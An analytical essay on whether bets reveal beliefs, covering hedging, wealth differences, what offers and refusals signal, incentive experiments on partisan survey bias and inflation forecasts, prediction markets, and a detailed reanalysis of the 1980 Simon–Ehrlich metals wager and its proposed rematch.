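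Someone now offers Ana even odds. For each dollar she stakes on the pool staying shut, she has a 70% chance of losing a good-summer dollar and a 30% chance of gaining a dollar worth four times as much. Measured in good-summer dollars, the expected loss is 0.7 and the expected gain is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so she should bet that the pool will stay shut, although she thinks it will probably open. On these assumptions her best stake is $5,000, which leaves her with $35,000 in a good summer and $15,000 in a bad one. She expects to lose $2,000 on the bet, much as people expect to lose money on fire insurance. If Nora heard about the bet and applied the break-even rule, she would wrongly conclude that Ana gave the pool less than a 50% chance of opening.

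A bet can also be a hedge against disappointment. Smith says he might bet on Sarah Palin becoming president, so that if it happened he would at least have won something. A commenter in *Bets do not necessarily reveal beliefs*, a LessWrong discussion of Smith's post, mentioned that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes. If they existed, he would be too proud of his work on them to mind losing, and if they didn't, winning would be some consolation for the wasted years.

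Decision theorists have known about this problem for decades. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is a standard account of how choices reveal probabilities, admitted to a colleague that the problem was serious but said he would live with it until something better came along. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines asking an expert in a remote country who will win its election. She expects one candidate to win, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that money would mean nothing to her afterwards. She will therefore bet on his opponent, which will mislead anyone who infers her beliefs from her bets. The problem is most extreme in bets on human extinction.

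The size of the stake can also change which outcome a bettor seems to think more likely. Baccelli describes a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that he gives a 50% chance of success. If she dies, he will become much more cautious about money, so that $100 is worth 10 units to him and $9 is worth 3. If she lives, each dollar is worth one unit. He can win a prize by correctly backing either her death, at 50%, or a particular way of surviving that he thinks 10% likely. With a $100 prize, he prefers to back the survival, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 units against 0.5 × 10 = 5. With a $9 prize, he prefers to back her death, though his beliefs haven't changed, because that bet is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

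Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes a way around the problem. A woman's husband is paralysed, and we want to know how likely she thinks he is to recover. He has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial and a 50% chance of a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he was given, so her bets about the drug should be honest. Suppose that in bets that count only if he recovers, she puts the chance that he got the drug at 75%, and in bets that count only if he doesn't, she puts it at one in three. These have to average out at the known 50%. If r is her overall probability of recovery, then

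0.75r + (1 − r)/3 = 0.5,

which gives r = 40%. She thinks a quarter of those recoveries, or 10% of all cases, would come with the placebo. Half of all cases involve the placebo, so her probability that he would recover without the drug is 20%.

This works in theory, but two bloggers in an argument will rarely have a suitable trial available. Tabarrok's more practical reply, on Marginal Revolution, was that Smith's arrangement was clever but unusual, because most personal bets concern things that nobody can trade elsewhere. He had once bet Caplan about how an expert would answer a question, and it's hard to see what could have offset that bet. Caplan added that if Smith needed months to learn portfolio theory, normal people probably don't apply it when they bet.

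Smith is right that bets don't necessarily reveal beliefs, and hedging is a serious problem when the bettor has a large stake in the event. But onlookers can often find out whether the bettor has such a stake. A $20 bet would do almost nothing to protect Ana from a $30,000 loss, so if she made one, it would more likely be to make a point.

### Unequal wealth

Suppose two people both think a claim is 60% likely to be true, and somebody offers each of them a $1,000 bet at even odds. One has $1 million and the other has $2,000. Each expects to gain $200. If extra dollars lose value as they did for Ana, someone with wealth w should accept an even-odds bet with stake S only if their probability of winning is above

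ln(w / (w − S)) / ln((w + S) / (w − S)).

For the millionaire this is barely over 50%, and for the other person it is about 63%. The millionaire should therefore accept the bet and the other person should refuse it, even though they believe the same thing.

Readers argued about this in the comments on Caplan's post calling non-bettors knaves. One said a very cautious person might turn down attractive odds even on the spelling of "antidisestablishmentarianism". Another replied that everyone has some odds at which they would bet, and that many people who cite risk aversion own shares through their pensions. Better odds can persuade a cautious person to bet, but they also make the bet less informative. If the person with $2,000 thought the claim was 50% likely, they would need the other side to put up $2,000 against their $1,000. An onlooker who saw them accept 2:1 would learn only that they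 thought the claim was more than one-third likely.

Small stakes work better. With $20 at stake instead of $1,000, the poorer person should accept at any confidence above about 50.3%. But small stakes also make bluffing cheap, since someone who privately gives the claim a 30% chance would lose only $8 on average by betting on it. One of Caplan's readers mocked him for risking "one family dinner every half-decade". Others answered that the real stake is public embarrassment, but someone objected that Caplan's own oath forbids the winner to shame the loser.

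Charity stakes suit people who dislike taking money from friends, but they don't remove the problem of unequal wealth, since the loser still pays. They also make the odds a person will accept depend on how much that person values money given to the charity, which is another unknown. If the loser gives $100 to a charity that both sides like, and you value each dollar it receives at 20 cents of your own, losing leaves you $80 worse off and winning leaves you only $20 better off. At even odds, you would need to be 80% sure to bet. Someone who valued the charity's dollars at 50 cents would need to be only 50% sure.

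The ratio of the stakes can't correct for a difference in wealth, because it already expresses a probability. If a millionaire and someone with $2,000 each risked 1% of their wealth, the millionaire would put up $10,000 against $20. Those are odds of 500:1, which the millionaire should refuse unless they were more than 99.8% certain. The objection from wealth therefore counts heavily against public dares for thousands of dollars, but hardly at all against a $20 bet.

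### What an offer reveals

In his follow-up on Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked whether offering to bet suggests that your view rests on private information that others can't easily check. If it does, the other person has a good reason to refuse. Suppose a stranger offers Nora the 4:1 bet on the pool. She thinks it is 90% likely to stay shut. She also thinks the stranger would have had a 50% chance of approaching her if it were going to open, since people who know about the repairs would see easy money, but only a 10% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the pool stays shut should fall to

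(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5),

or about 64%. At 4:1 she needs 80%, so she should refuse.

This strengthens Cowen's complaint about having hundreds of challengers. Suppose a blogger makes 100 claims, each with 80% confidence, and 80 of them are true. If he bet $40 to win $10 on each, he would break even. But his readers choose which claims to challenge, and they will tend to choose those they know most about. If they pick 30 claims, of which 15 are false, he wins $150 and loses $600, even though his stated confidence was exactly right.

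Defenders of the norm see the information in an offer as one of its benefits. In the comments under a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that it's reasonable to change your mind when someone is willing to pay a cost to show what they believe. A reader of Caplan's 2021 post on Econlib remembered losing three or four bets to a brother as a young teenager, having felt completely certain each time. The reader lost less than $10 in total and learned that the brother was probably right when he was willing to bet.

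One of Hanson's critics compared two people who each propose an electronic circuit, one offering a bet that it works and the other an analysis of it. The analysis is better evidence, and the bet may even suggest that the bettor can't provide an analysis. Another reader on Econlib contrasted disputes over simple facts with public arguments about policy. If two people without internet access disagree about the capital of Turkey, a willingness to bet tells you a lot, because one of them may remember the answer. In a public argument about policy, where both sides have read the same studies, neither is likely to be hiding a decisive fact. The fear that the other person knows something you don't is therefore a good reason to refuse a stranger's odd bet, but a poor reason to refuse one on a well-studied public question.

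### Unpopular ideas at long odds

Other commenters on Overcoming Bias worried that pressure to bet would make people conform. Hanson's markets reward someone who is right against the crowd, but personal bets are usually at even odds. Caplan had complained that wrong people won't bet. One commenter suggested that some of them have ideas that are probably wrong but would be very valuable if right, so they would be foolish to accept even odds.

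A researcher might give her theory a 10% chance of being true when everyone else gives it 1%. At even odds, she would lose $80 on average for each $100 staked. At 30:1, for each dollar she stakes, she expects to gain $2.10 and an opponent who gives the theory a 1% chance expects to gain 69 cents. Long odds can therefore make the bet attractive to both sides. The commenter accepted that people could negotiate such odds, but thought they would rarely agree on ones that were fair to the idea.

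Even if they agreed, the opponent would have to tie up $30 to win $1, possibly for many years. If the researcher's estimate is right, she will lose nine times out of ten, and an audience that counts wins and losses will take her for a crank. A reader noted under the Econlib post about Cowen's lost bet that accepting 20:1 on something you think is 10% likely is a good bet that you still expect to lose. The researcher may also have nothing to bet on yet. Another reader, who was promoting his own theory, said under Caplan's "knaves" post that a young science often lacks concepts precise enough for a resolution criterion, and that he had failed to find a prediction from his theory that he could bet on.

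Dourado, who mostly sides with Tabarrok, thought the norm probably pushes people to repeat conventional views to avoid being challenged. He argued that some bullshit turns out to be true, so society may gain from having a lot of it to test. Cowen noted that few of the scientists who influenced him most bet in public, and guessed that most of them would have considered betting a publicity stunt. This is weak evidence, since few scientists bet in public, whatever their quality.

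*Cheap Talk* (Farrell 2009), a response to Cowen on the blog Crooked Timber, suggests why people disagree so much about betting on beliefs. People who see commentators as political actors think those who urged a disastrous war ought to answer for it, while people who see them as a source of new ideas find penalties for being wrong less appealing. Hanson had already exempted people who merely offer an interesting idea, which removes much of the worry about discouraging new ideas. The worry still applies to someone strongly committed to an unlikely theory, because betting at long odds limits the money she could lose but does less to protect her reputation.

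### A traders' custom

In 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer challenged the blogger Scott Alexander to a bet about AI and the economy. A commenter on deBoer's post called betting "a social norm imported from the culture of traders". The commenter argued that people who make bets all day look suspicious if they suddenly become too scared to make one, but that it's unfair to apply the same test to normal people. Cowen had said something similar in 2009, when he called measuring commitment mainly in money an "odd economistic view". He pointed out that giving your wife cash on Valentine's Day can backfire.

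The history is not quite right, since Kant treated betting as the usual test of belief, and another of deBoer's commenters recalled that British gentlemen's clubs kept books of their members' wagers. But the point about interpretation doesn't depend on where the custom came from. Refusing a bet is strong evidence of a bluff only where sincere people rarely refuse, which may be true on a trading floor but probably isn't in most other places. Carden (2013), an economist who supports the norm, offered to bet that public intellectuals would adopt it within ten years, but only at favorable odds.

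A defender of betting in the same thread asked why anyone should care what a normal person thinks about AI unless that person bets. They added that the money didn't matter, and that the value was in having specific conditions to check later. A dated public prediction would provide those conditions without anyone having to gamble.

### What a refusal shows

Caplan claimed in a 2021 Econlib post that someone who refuses to make any bets knows, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. Sumner is a good test of this claim because he refuses to bet but publishes his probabilities. Before the 2024 election he gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning, when betting markets gave 60% to 65%. At the midpoint of that range, he could have expected a $100 bet to earn him $20. He explains on Econlib that this wasn't worth the trouble of opening an account. He could have expected a $10,000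 bet to earn him $2,000, but he regards the money as his wife's too and knows that she wouldn't enjoy seeing him lose it. He also feels bad when he wins money from a friend, and he expects that if he accepted one challenge, hostile readers would pester him with many more.

Given Sumner's reasons, a refusal seems hard to interpret when the stakes are either small or large. Suppose someone says they are certain of a claim but won't risk $100 to win $10. Even if they are 99% sure, the bet is worth only $8.90 to them on average, and they may not want to spend half an hour agreeing on terms for that. A bet large enough to justify the half hour may also frighten a cautious person or start an argument at home. A refusal is most informative when the stakes are between these extremes, the terms are already clear, and the person trusts the other side to pay.

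It also matters what a person does after declining a bet. A reader of Caplan's 2016 post observed that people can call a large bet too risky and a small one meaningless, but they can always make a counteroffer. Someone who proposes different odds, or who declines the money but states a probability, still gives the audience most of the information a bet would have. If they do neither and keep claiming to be certain, they are more likely to be exaggerating. That suspicion is even fairer when they want others to act on the claim. Another reader argued that if you aren't confident enough to risk a tiny part of your savings, you shouldn't be confident enough to support a law that restricts other people's freedom.

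None of this is direct evidence of whether the claim is true. If Nora refuses every version of the bet and still says there is "no chance" of the pool opening, Tom can reasonably suspect that she is less sure than she sounds. But to find out whether the pool will open, he would do better to ask the engineer.

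## Whether money at stake makes people more accurate

If a bet is a tax on bullshit, people should say fewer false things when errors cost them money. Political scientists have tested something close to this, because polls often find Democrats and Republicans disagreeing about plain facts. US unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under a Republican president. In a 1988 national survey, over 80% of strong Republicans but only about 30% of strong Democrats said unemployment had improved. The Democrats may have believed their answer, or they may have been refusing to give the other side credit. If researchers pay for correct answers, people who are only cheering for their party have a reason to say what they believe.

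### Paying partisans for correct answers

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two such experiments, one within a large national survey in 2008 and one in 2012 with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs. Paying participants for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by slightly more than half. In Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), Tabarrok presented an earlier version of the paper as evidence for his slogan.

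In the 2012 experiment, some people could also earn a smaller amount by answering "don't know", and this brought the reduction to about 80%. To see why it might help, suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 70% chance that unemployment fell under a Republican president and a 30% chance that it rose. If a correct answer pays $1, saying that it rose costs 40 cents on average, so the Democrat will give that answer only if siding with the party is worth more than 40 cents. But a Democrat who thinks the two answers equally likely loses nothing by giving the party's answer. If "don't know" pays 60 cents, that guess costs 10 cents on average, and only people who are more than 60% sure earn more on average by answering. Bullock and colleagues in effect paid people to recant, which Caplan's oath only allows them to do. Much of the gap that remained under the simpler payment seems to have come from people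 who knew they were guessing.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked nationally representative samples about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol. In 2004, 618 people completed the survey, and a random subset could earn $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people completed a similar survey. A third of them could earn $2 per correct answer, and another third read an appeal that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. Time limits of about a minute per question made it harder to look up answers.

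They measured bias as the share of errors that flattered the respondent's own party minus the share that flattered the other party. Over both years, payment reduced this from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1. The standard error on that 5.4-point reduction is 2.6 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as big. The 2008 results, in rounded percentages, also show that reducing bias is different from making people accurate.

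| | No incentive | Appeal for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that flatter own party | 38.3 | 34.9 | 34.1 |
| Correct answers | 33.2 | 33.5 | 35.7 |
| Errors that flatter the other party | 28.4 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| Bias | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The appeal cost nothing and reduced bias as much as payment did, but people who read it gave hardly any more correct answers. Mostly, they made errors in the opposite direction instead. Payment did somewhat better, raising the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5% over both years. That gain is real, but small for anyone who hopes that stakes will rid public debate of falsehoods.

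Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects on bias. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises a 2026 review by the political scientist Matthew Graham, who reanalysed 44 studies covering 242 questions. On average, methods for discouraging cheering cut the gap between the parties by about 25%, while payments cut it by about a third. In the two experiments that varied the amount, larger payments did not convincingly work better than smaller ones.

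### Betting on Trump's return

Some political claims are hard to test this way because people don't accept the same authorities. If a researcher pays for the "correct" answer about whether fraud decided the 2020 election, a respondent may guess what the researcher believes. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this problem by asking for a prediction. In late November 2020, Donald Trump and his allies were saying that evidence of fraud would overturn the result. Graham and Yair asked 932 Republicans on Mechanical Turk who would be president on 21 January. They then let each respondent choose between two tickets for a $100 draw, one valid only if Trump was president that day and the other only if Joe Biden was.

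Without money involved, 26.6% predicted that Trump would stay in office, but only 20.9% chose the Trump ticket when money was at stake. Roughly a fifth of those who had predicted he would stay seem not to have meant it. The rest chose a ticket that turned out to be worthless.

In July 2021, some Republicans expected Trump to return to office by the end of August. Graham and Yair randomly assigned people either to answer a plain question about this or to choose a ticket for a $500 draw. Among 2,064 Republicans, 14.9% of those asked the plain question predicted his return, compared with 14.5% of those offered a ticket, a difference that chance could easily produce. When Graham and Yair then offered tickets to the first group, its figure fell only to 13.8%.

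Graham and Yair conclude that most of these people were sincere, which is probably right but depends on how much the tickets were worth. A $500 prize split among 4,885 respondents is about 10 cents each. Someone who privately gave Trump a 10% chance of returning would have given up about 8 cents by choosing his ticket, and might have thought showing loyalty was worth that much. The tickets also amounted to bets at even odds, so they couldn't distinguish someone who was 55% sure from someone who was certain. In separate questions, only about half of those who said fraud had decided the election were confident of it.

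If these Republicans were sincere, the result suggests a limit to the slogan. A tax on bullshit can discourage people from saying things they don't believe, but the prospect of money didn't make these people reconsider their beliefs.

### Revealing a belief and thinking harder

Payment could reduce errors in two ways. It could lead people to report a belief they already hold. For example, a Democrat who knows that unemployment fell might say so. It could also lead people to think harder or look something up, and so arrive at a more accurate belief. Only the effect on reporting matters to an audience trying to catch a bluffer. LessWrong users who bet to improve their own judgment hope that betting will make their beliefs more accurate.

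Khanna and Sood (2017) provide some of the best evidence that payment reveals beliefs. They showed people numerical data, asked what conclusion the data supported, and offered a random group a small payment for accurately reporting what they had learned. Without the payment, some people gave a wrong answer that suited their politics even though they had worked out the right one. In the surveys by Prior and colleagues, incentives reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics and made no difference to those who knew little. This is also consistent with payment revealing beliefs, since people who don't know the answer can't report it even when paid.

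Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, let people search for information before they answered questions on topics such as climate change and gun sales. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about a third but didn't change which sources people chose. If the money had mainly made people more careful, we might have expected them to consult less partisan sources.

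But many people have no settled belief to reveal. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, point out that people often construct survey answers on the spot. Someone asked about unemployment may think only that the president is doing a bad job, or may also remember that their sister found work easily. Payment could encourage people to think further, much as Kant thought a larger stake would. The resulting data would look the same as if payment had made people stop lying about their beliefs.

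Inflation forecasts resemble bets more closely, because nobody can look up the answer. *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) asked Americans to predict inflation over the next year, collecting about 1,000 responses in September 2024 and another 1,000 in March 2025, after Trump had replaced Biden. Everyone received $2 at the start. A year later, some would receive $4 regardless of their forecast, and others would receive up to $10 depending on how close theirs was. The table gives each group's mean forecast, with the median in brackets.

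| | No payment for accuracy | Payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2024, under Biden** | | |
| Democrats | 2.1% (2.0%) | 0.2% (1.9%) |
| Republicans | 7.3% (3.0%) | 2.4% (2.0%) |
| Independents | 8.4% (3.0%) | 3.4% (2.5%) |
| **March 2025, under Trump** | | |
| Democrats | 14.9% (5.0%) | 6.3% (4.0%) |
| Republicans | −1.6% (1.8%) | −0.6% (2.0%) |
| Independents | 4.4% (3.5%) | 5.5% (3.5%) |

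Rholes and Wabitsch calculate that payment removed about 70% of the difference between the two parties' forecasts. They measure the difference by the area between the parties' cumulative distributions, which gives heavy weight to extreme answers. The gap between the median forecasts shrank less. In March 2025 it was 3.2 points without payment and 2.0 points with it, a reduction of a little over a third.

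They attribute most of the disagreement to "cheap talk", meaning answers people give because nothing depends on them. Their best evidence is that payment moved Republicans most under Biden and Democrats most under Trump, although the task was the same. However, supporters of the party out of power also made the most extreme forecasts, so thinking a little more could have improved their answers the most. Payment also cut independents' average forecast by five points in September 2024, which is harder to explain as partisan cheering because they had no party, though some may have leaned towards one.

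An earlier paper from the same project gives further evidence that cheering for one's own side is an incomplete explanation. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) found that payment made people put in more effort, reduced their overestimates of inflation by 3.4 percentage points, and cut disagreement by a third. It also closed the gap between men's and women's forecasts. Women usually predict higher inflation than men in these surveys, and it's hard to see how cheering for a side would explain that difference.

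Graham ran his own experiment in April and May 2025, with over 2,800 US adults and extra measures meant to distinguish lying from biased reasoning. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, the parties' different views of the economy were probably sincere. Graham accepts that payment shrinks the gap on quiz questions about economic statistics. The quiz experiments support the idea that payment reveals beliefs, at least for some people, while the inflation forecasts suggest that it also makes people think harder. None of the experiments gives a reliable estimate of how much each effect contributes.

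### Real money and play money

Prediction markets allow a different comparison, between people who trade with their own money and people who trade with play money. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber et al., 2004) compared prices on two websites for 208 American football games in the 2003 season. TradeSports users risked real money, while NewsFutures users traded play money, which the most successful could spend on prizes. The play-money prices predicted the games as well as the real-money prices did.

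Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that two effects had cancelled out. Real money may give traders more reason to look for information, but it also lets a rich fan with poor judgment move the price, whereas play-money traders can bet heavily only if they have been right before. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) later compared the two kinds of market on a wider range of events and found that real money was more accurate outside sport. One possible reason is that football fans study the teams for fun, while few people research duller questions unless they can profit from it.

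The football result is weaker evidence about stakes than it may seem. Play-money traders still compete for rank and prizes, so it compares two kinds of reward. A market price also depends on who chooses to trade and how much weight each trader gets, so it can be accurate even if stakes don't improve anyone's judgment. Still, the result should reassure people who use Manifold, where most betting has been in play money, or Metaculus, where forecasters stake nothing.

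### From anonymous surveys to public bets

People in the survey experiments could win money but couldn't lose any of their own. They couldn't choose their questions or negotiate the odds, and most of the questions had answers in official statistics. A public bet on AI may take years to settle, and the parties may argue about whether the criterion was met. The inflation experiment suggests that even a payment of at most $10 still has an effect when it is delayed by a year, but a year is short for a bet on AI timelines.

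Anonymity matters too. An anonymous survey respondent who gives an answer because it favors their party gets only some private satisfaction, which a dollar or two can outweigh. A public figure who makes a bold claim about AI may gain readers or funding, which a $100 stake is unlikely to outweigh. But losing a bet under their own name could also damage their reputation, which could hurt them much more than losing the money. In PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020), Peterson said that party differences might shrink further on topics where being wrong has worse consequences. Public bets could therefore be more effective than these small payments, but the survey experiments can't show whether they are.

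People who argue about AI for a living probably benefit less from thinking harder. Two minutes of thought can greatly improve a forecast of next year's inflation by someone who has never considered it, but a person who has written about AI timelines for a decade has already done most of the thinking that a $100 bet might prompt.

Public bets on AI are also too rare to show an effect of the size found in surveys. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5%, researchers would need about 2,000 independent answers with payment and another 2,000 without.

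## The Simon–Ehrlich wager on resource prices

Public bets on large questions are so rare that arguments about the betting norm often rely on one famous case. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on the prices of five metals. Ehrlich lost, and admirers of the norm still cite the bet as the time a prophet of doom had to pay up. Other researchers have since recalculated the bet with starting dates in nearly every year of the twentieth century, so we have an unusually good idea of how much one lost bet can show.

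Ehrlich, who taught at Stanford, became famous with *The Population Bomb* (1968). He argued that a growing population would use up the planet's resources, push their prices up steeply and bring widespread famine. Simon, at the University of Maryland, accepted that population growth could cause temporary shortages but thought people would overcome them. When a material becomes expensive, people use less of it, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. According to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*, a defence of Simon by Pooley and Tupy, he expected these responses to leave prices lower than before the shortage.

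Ehrlich had written that if he were a gambler, he would "take even money" that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon replied in Social Science Quarterly, offering to stake $10,000 on his belief that the cost of raw materials "will not rise in the long run". His opponent could pick any material whose price governments didn't control, and any date more than a year away.

Simon excluded government-controlled materials because price caps can hide shortages and quotas can create them. In a free market, a material that becomes harder to get should become more expensive. Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Metals have published prices and their deposits don't renew, so they seem a fair test of whether the world is running out of resources.

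Hannah Ritchie remarks in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) that metals were still a strange choice for Ehrlich, because much of his work was about food. Ehrlich later wrote that he and his colleagues had never considered metals a critical indicator. They accepted the bet so that Simon couldn't accuse environmental scientists of being unwilling to back their claims with money. The pressure to bet, which Caplan wants more of, had led them to accept a test they didn't much believe in.

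### How Ehrlich came to owe $576.07

The two sides signed a contract in October 1980. On paper, Ehrlich's side bought $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. In September 1990, they would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the total had risen, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if the total had fallen. Simon had by then cut the basket from $10,000 to $1,000, saying that the principle mattered more than the amount. Ehrlich's side complained about the cut, which ended up saving them over $5,000.

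Tin shows how the settlement worked. In 1980, tin cost $8.72 a pound, so $200 bought about 23 pounds. US consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so the same amount of tin would have cost $316 in 1990 if its price had kept up with inflation. Instead, the price fell to $3.88 a pound and the 23 pounds cost $89, so Ehrlich's side owed the difference of $227 on tin alone.

| | Tin | All five metals |
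|---|---|---|
| Cost in 1980 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 1980 cost in 1990 dollars | $316 | $1,580 |
| Actual cost in 1990 | $89 | $1,004 |
| Owed to Simon | $227 | $576 |

The $1,004 is inferred from the size of the payment. The real price of the basket had fallen by about 36%, a figure Human Progress also gives. Some accounts, such as Capitalism Magazine's *Reason vs Faith* (1998), compare the payment with the original $1,000 and conclude that the metals lost more than half their value. The price changes rule this out. In Our World in Data's annual averages, tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% in real terms, copper by around 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. Even if the tin and tungsten had become worthless, the basket could hardly have lost more than half its value.

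The inflation adjustment therefore decided the bet. In nominal dollars, the five metals together cost almost exactly what they had ten years before, so without the adjustment hardly any money would have changed hands. The adjustment was still right, because metal doesn't become scarcer when the dollar loses value.

In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07. Ehrlich enclosed a sheet of metal prices but no note, according to *The Bet*, Weeks's (2014) review of Paul Sabin's history of the wager.

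Unlike the bets in the swimming pool example, this contract made the amount owed depend on how far prices moved. Suppose someone thought there was a 70% chance that the metals would become 20% cheaper and a 30% chance that they would double in price. They would think Ehrlich's side likely to lose, but should still have taken it, because the average change is a rise of 16%. Accepting the contract therefore showed which way someone expected prices to move on average, but not that they thought a rise more likely than a fall. Simon also took the larger risk, because his possible losses had no limit, while Ehrlich's side could lose no more than about $1,580.

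### Rerunning the bet

In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) examined whether Simon was right or just chose a good decade. They used US government price data to simulate the bet from every possible starting year between 1900 and 1998, each time with equal dollar amounts of the five metals, and checked the real price ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of these bets and Simon 38.4%. The decade they actually bet on, 1980 to 1990, was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side.

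Human Progress, defending Simon, measured metal prices in working time, dividing them by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers instead of adjusting for consumer prices. It also excluded bets that would have come due while the United States was at war, because the 1980 contract was void in that case.

| Rerun | Period | Prices compared with | Ten-year bets | Simon wins | Ehrlich wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
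| Kiel and colleagues | 1900–2008 | Consumer prices | 99 | 38.4% | 61.6% |
| Human Progress | 1900–2019 | Hourly pay | 110 | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| Human Progress, without war years | 1900–2019 | Hourly pay | 73 | 69.9% | 30.1% |

Comparing metal prices with pay helps Simon because pay has grown much faster than consumer prices. Between 1900 and 2019 the cash price of the five metals rose about 30-fold and blue-collar hourly pay about 236-fold, so a worker in 2019 needed 87% less working time to buy the same metals. Most of that drop comes from workers becoming more productive at everything. It shows that ordinary people can afford more metal than their great-grandparents could, which counts against Ehrlich's general gloom, but the two men's bet compared metal prices with consumer prices.

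The war adjustment is less convincing. Human Progress counts Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror as wars, although Congress declared none of them. This removes a third of the bets, including many that would have ended during the commodity boom of the 2000s, when Ehrlich's side would have done best.

That boom also strongly affects the earlier result. In a 2009 working paper version of *Luck or Skill*, with data only to 2007, Ehrlich's average gain was 10.5%. Adding one more decade, 1998 to 2008, raised it to 12.8%, which implies that the metals more than tripled in real price in that time. The start date also matters in a rerun by the investor Paul Kedrosky, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010). Simon would have won eight of the ten bets that began in the 1980s but only four of the ten that began in the 1990s.

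All these percentages are also weaker evidence than they look, because the bets overlap. A bet that runs from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with one that runs from 1951 to 1961. The 99 bets of Kiel and colleagues cover only about eleven separate decades. Ehrlich's share is roughly seven out of eleven, and eleven tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads 27% of the time. Ritchie looked at separate decades and each metal by itself, and found that each man would have won about half the bets.

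In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Emmett and Grabowski treated Simon as an investor who had sold Ehrlich's metals short. They simulated many possible price histories, and Simon won 37% of the simulated bets, according to *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), a blog post about their paper. They thought he should have insisted on a basket of as many resources as possible. If he believed that resources in general would get cheaper, letting Ehrlich pick five exposed him to chance events in five particular markets.

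Accidents of this kind helped Simon in the end. Tin accounted for about 40% of the cheque, and an international cartel had propped up the price of tin until it ran out of money in 1985. The price collapse that followed is weak evidence of whether the world was running out of tin.

### What one decade could prove

Simon and Ehrlich both made claims about the long run. Econlib cites an index of industrial commodity prices that fell by about 1% a year in real terms from 1862 to 1999. That amounts to a fall of about three-quarters over the 137 years, but only about 10% over ten years. Price swings can easily hide a decline that small, since the price of a basket of commodities can triple in one decade.

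A rough calculation shows how far the result should have moved an undecided onlooker. Metals did not run out in the twentieth century, and by the count of Kiel and colleagues their real price still fell in only 38% of ten-year periods. Suppose that in a world that really was running out, it would fall in 20% of them. Someone who began at 50% should then have raised their probability that Simon was right to

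0.38 / (0.38 + 0.20),

or about 66%. The size of the fall might justify going a little higher. This is worth knowing, but it is a long way from the proof that Simon's admirers often take it to be.

Long-run prices are better evidence for Simon than the bet is. Ritchie points out that the five metals cost about as much in real terms as they did in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices measure only relative scarcity. If every resource became scarcer at the same rate, the price of copper relative to other resources need not change. That may be true, but it would make Ehrlich's claim very hard to test with prices, which is how he had agreed to test it.

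Ehrlich died in March 2026. In Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a friend of thirty years recalled him admitting that he hadn't known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets drive down commodity prices. He had also come to think that the most important things nature provides, such as a stable climate and clean air, have no market price. A bet on those would need indicators other than prices.

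### The rejected rematch

According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, Simon proposed another bet in a San Francisco Chronicle article on 12 May 1995, challenging environmentalists to bet that "any trend pertaining to material human welfare" would get worse. Three days later Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends, mostly comparing 1994 with 2004.

Five of the predictions were about the air and climate: higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, more nitrous oxide, more ozone in the lower atmosphere and more sulphur dioxide from Asia. Four were about food: less cropland, soil, grain and ocean fish per person. Another three were less tropical forest, less firewood per person in developing countries, and fewer species. The last three were more deaths from AIDS, falling sperm counts along with more reproductive disorders, and a wider wealth gap between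 the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

Simon turned down all 15 bets that Ehrlich and Schneider offered. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents had offered to bet on the weather or the condition of the track instead. He wanted to bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy, illness and food prices. Ehrlich and Schneider's stated reasons for their list partly support him. According to Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch*, they included warming because it could bring more droughts and floods, but they didn't offer to bet on the damage these would cause.

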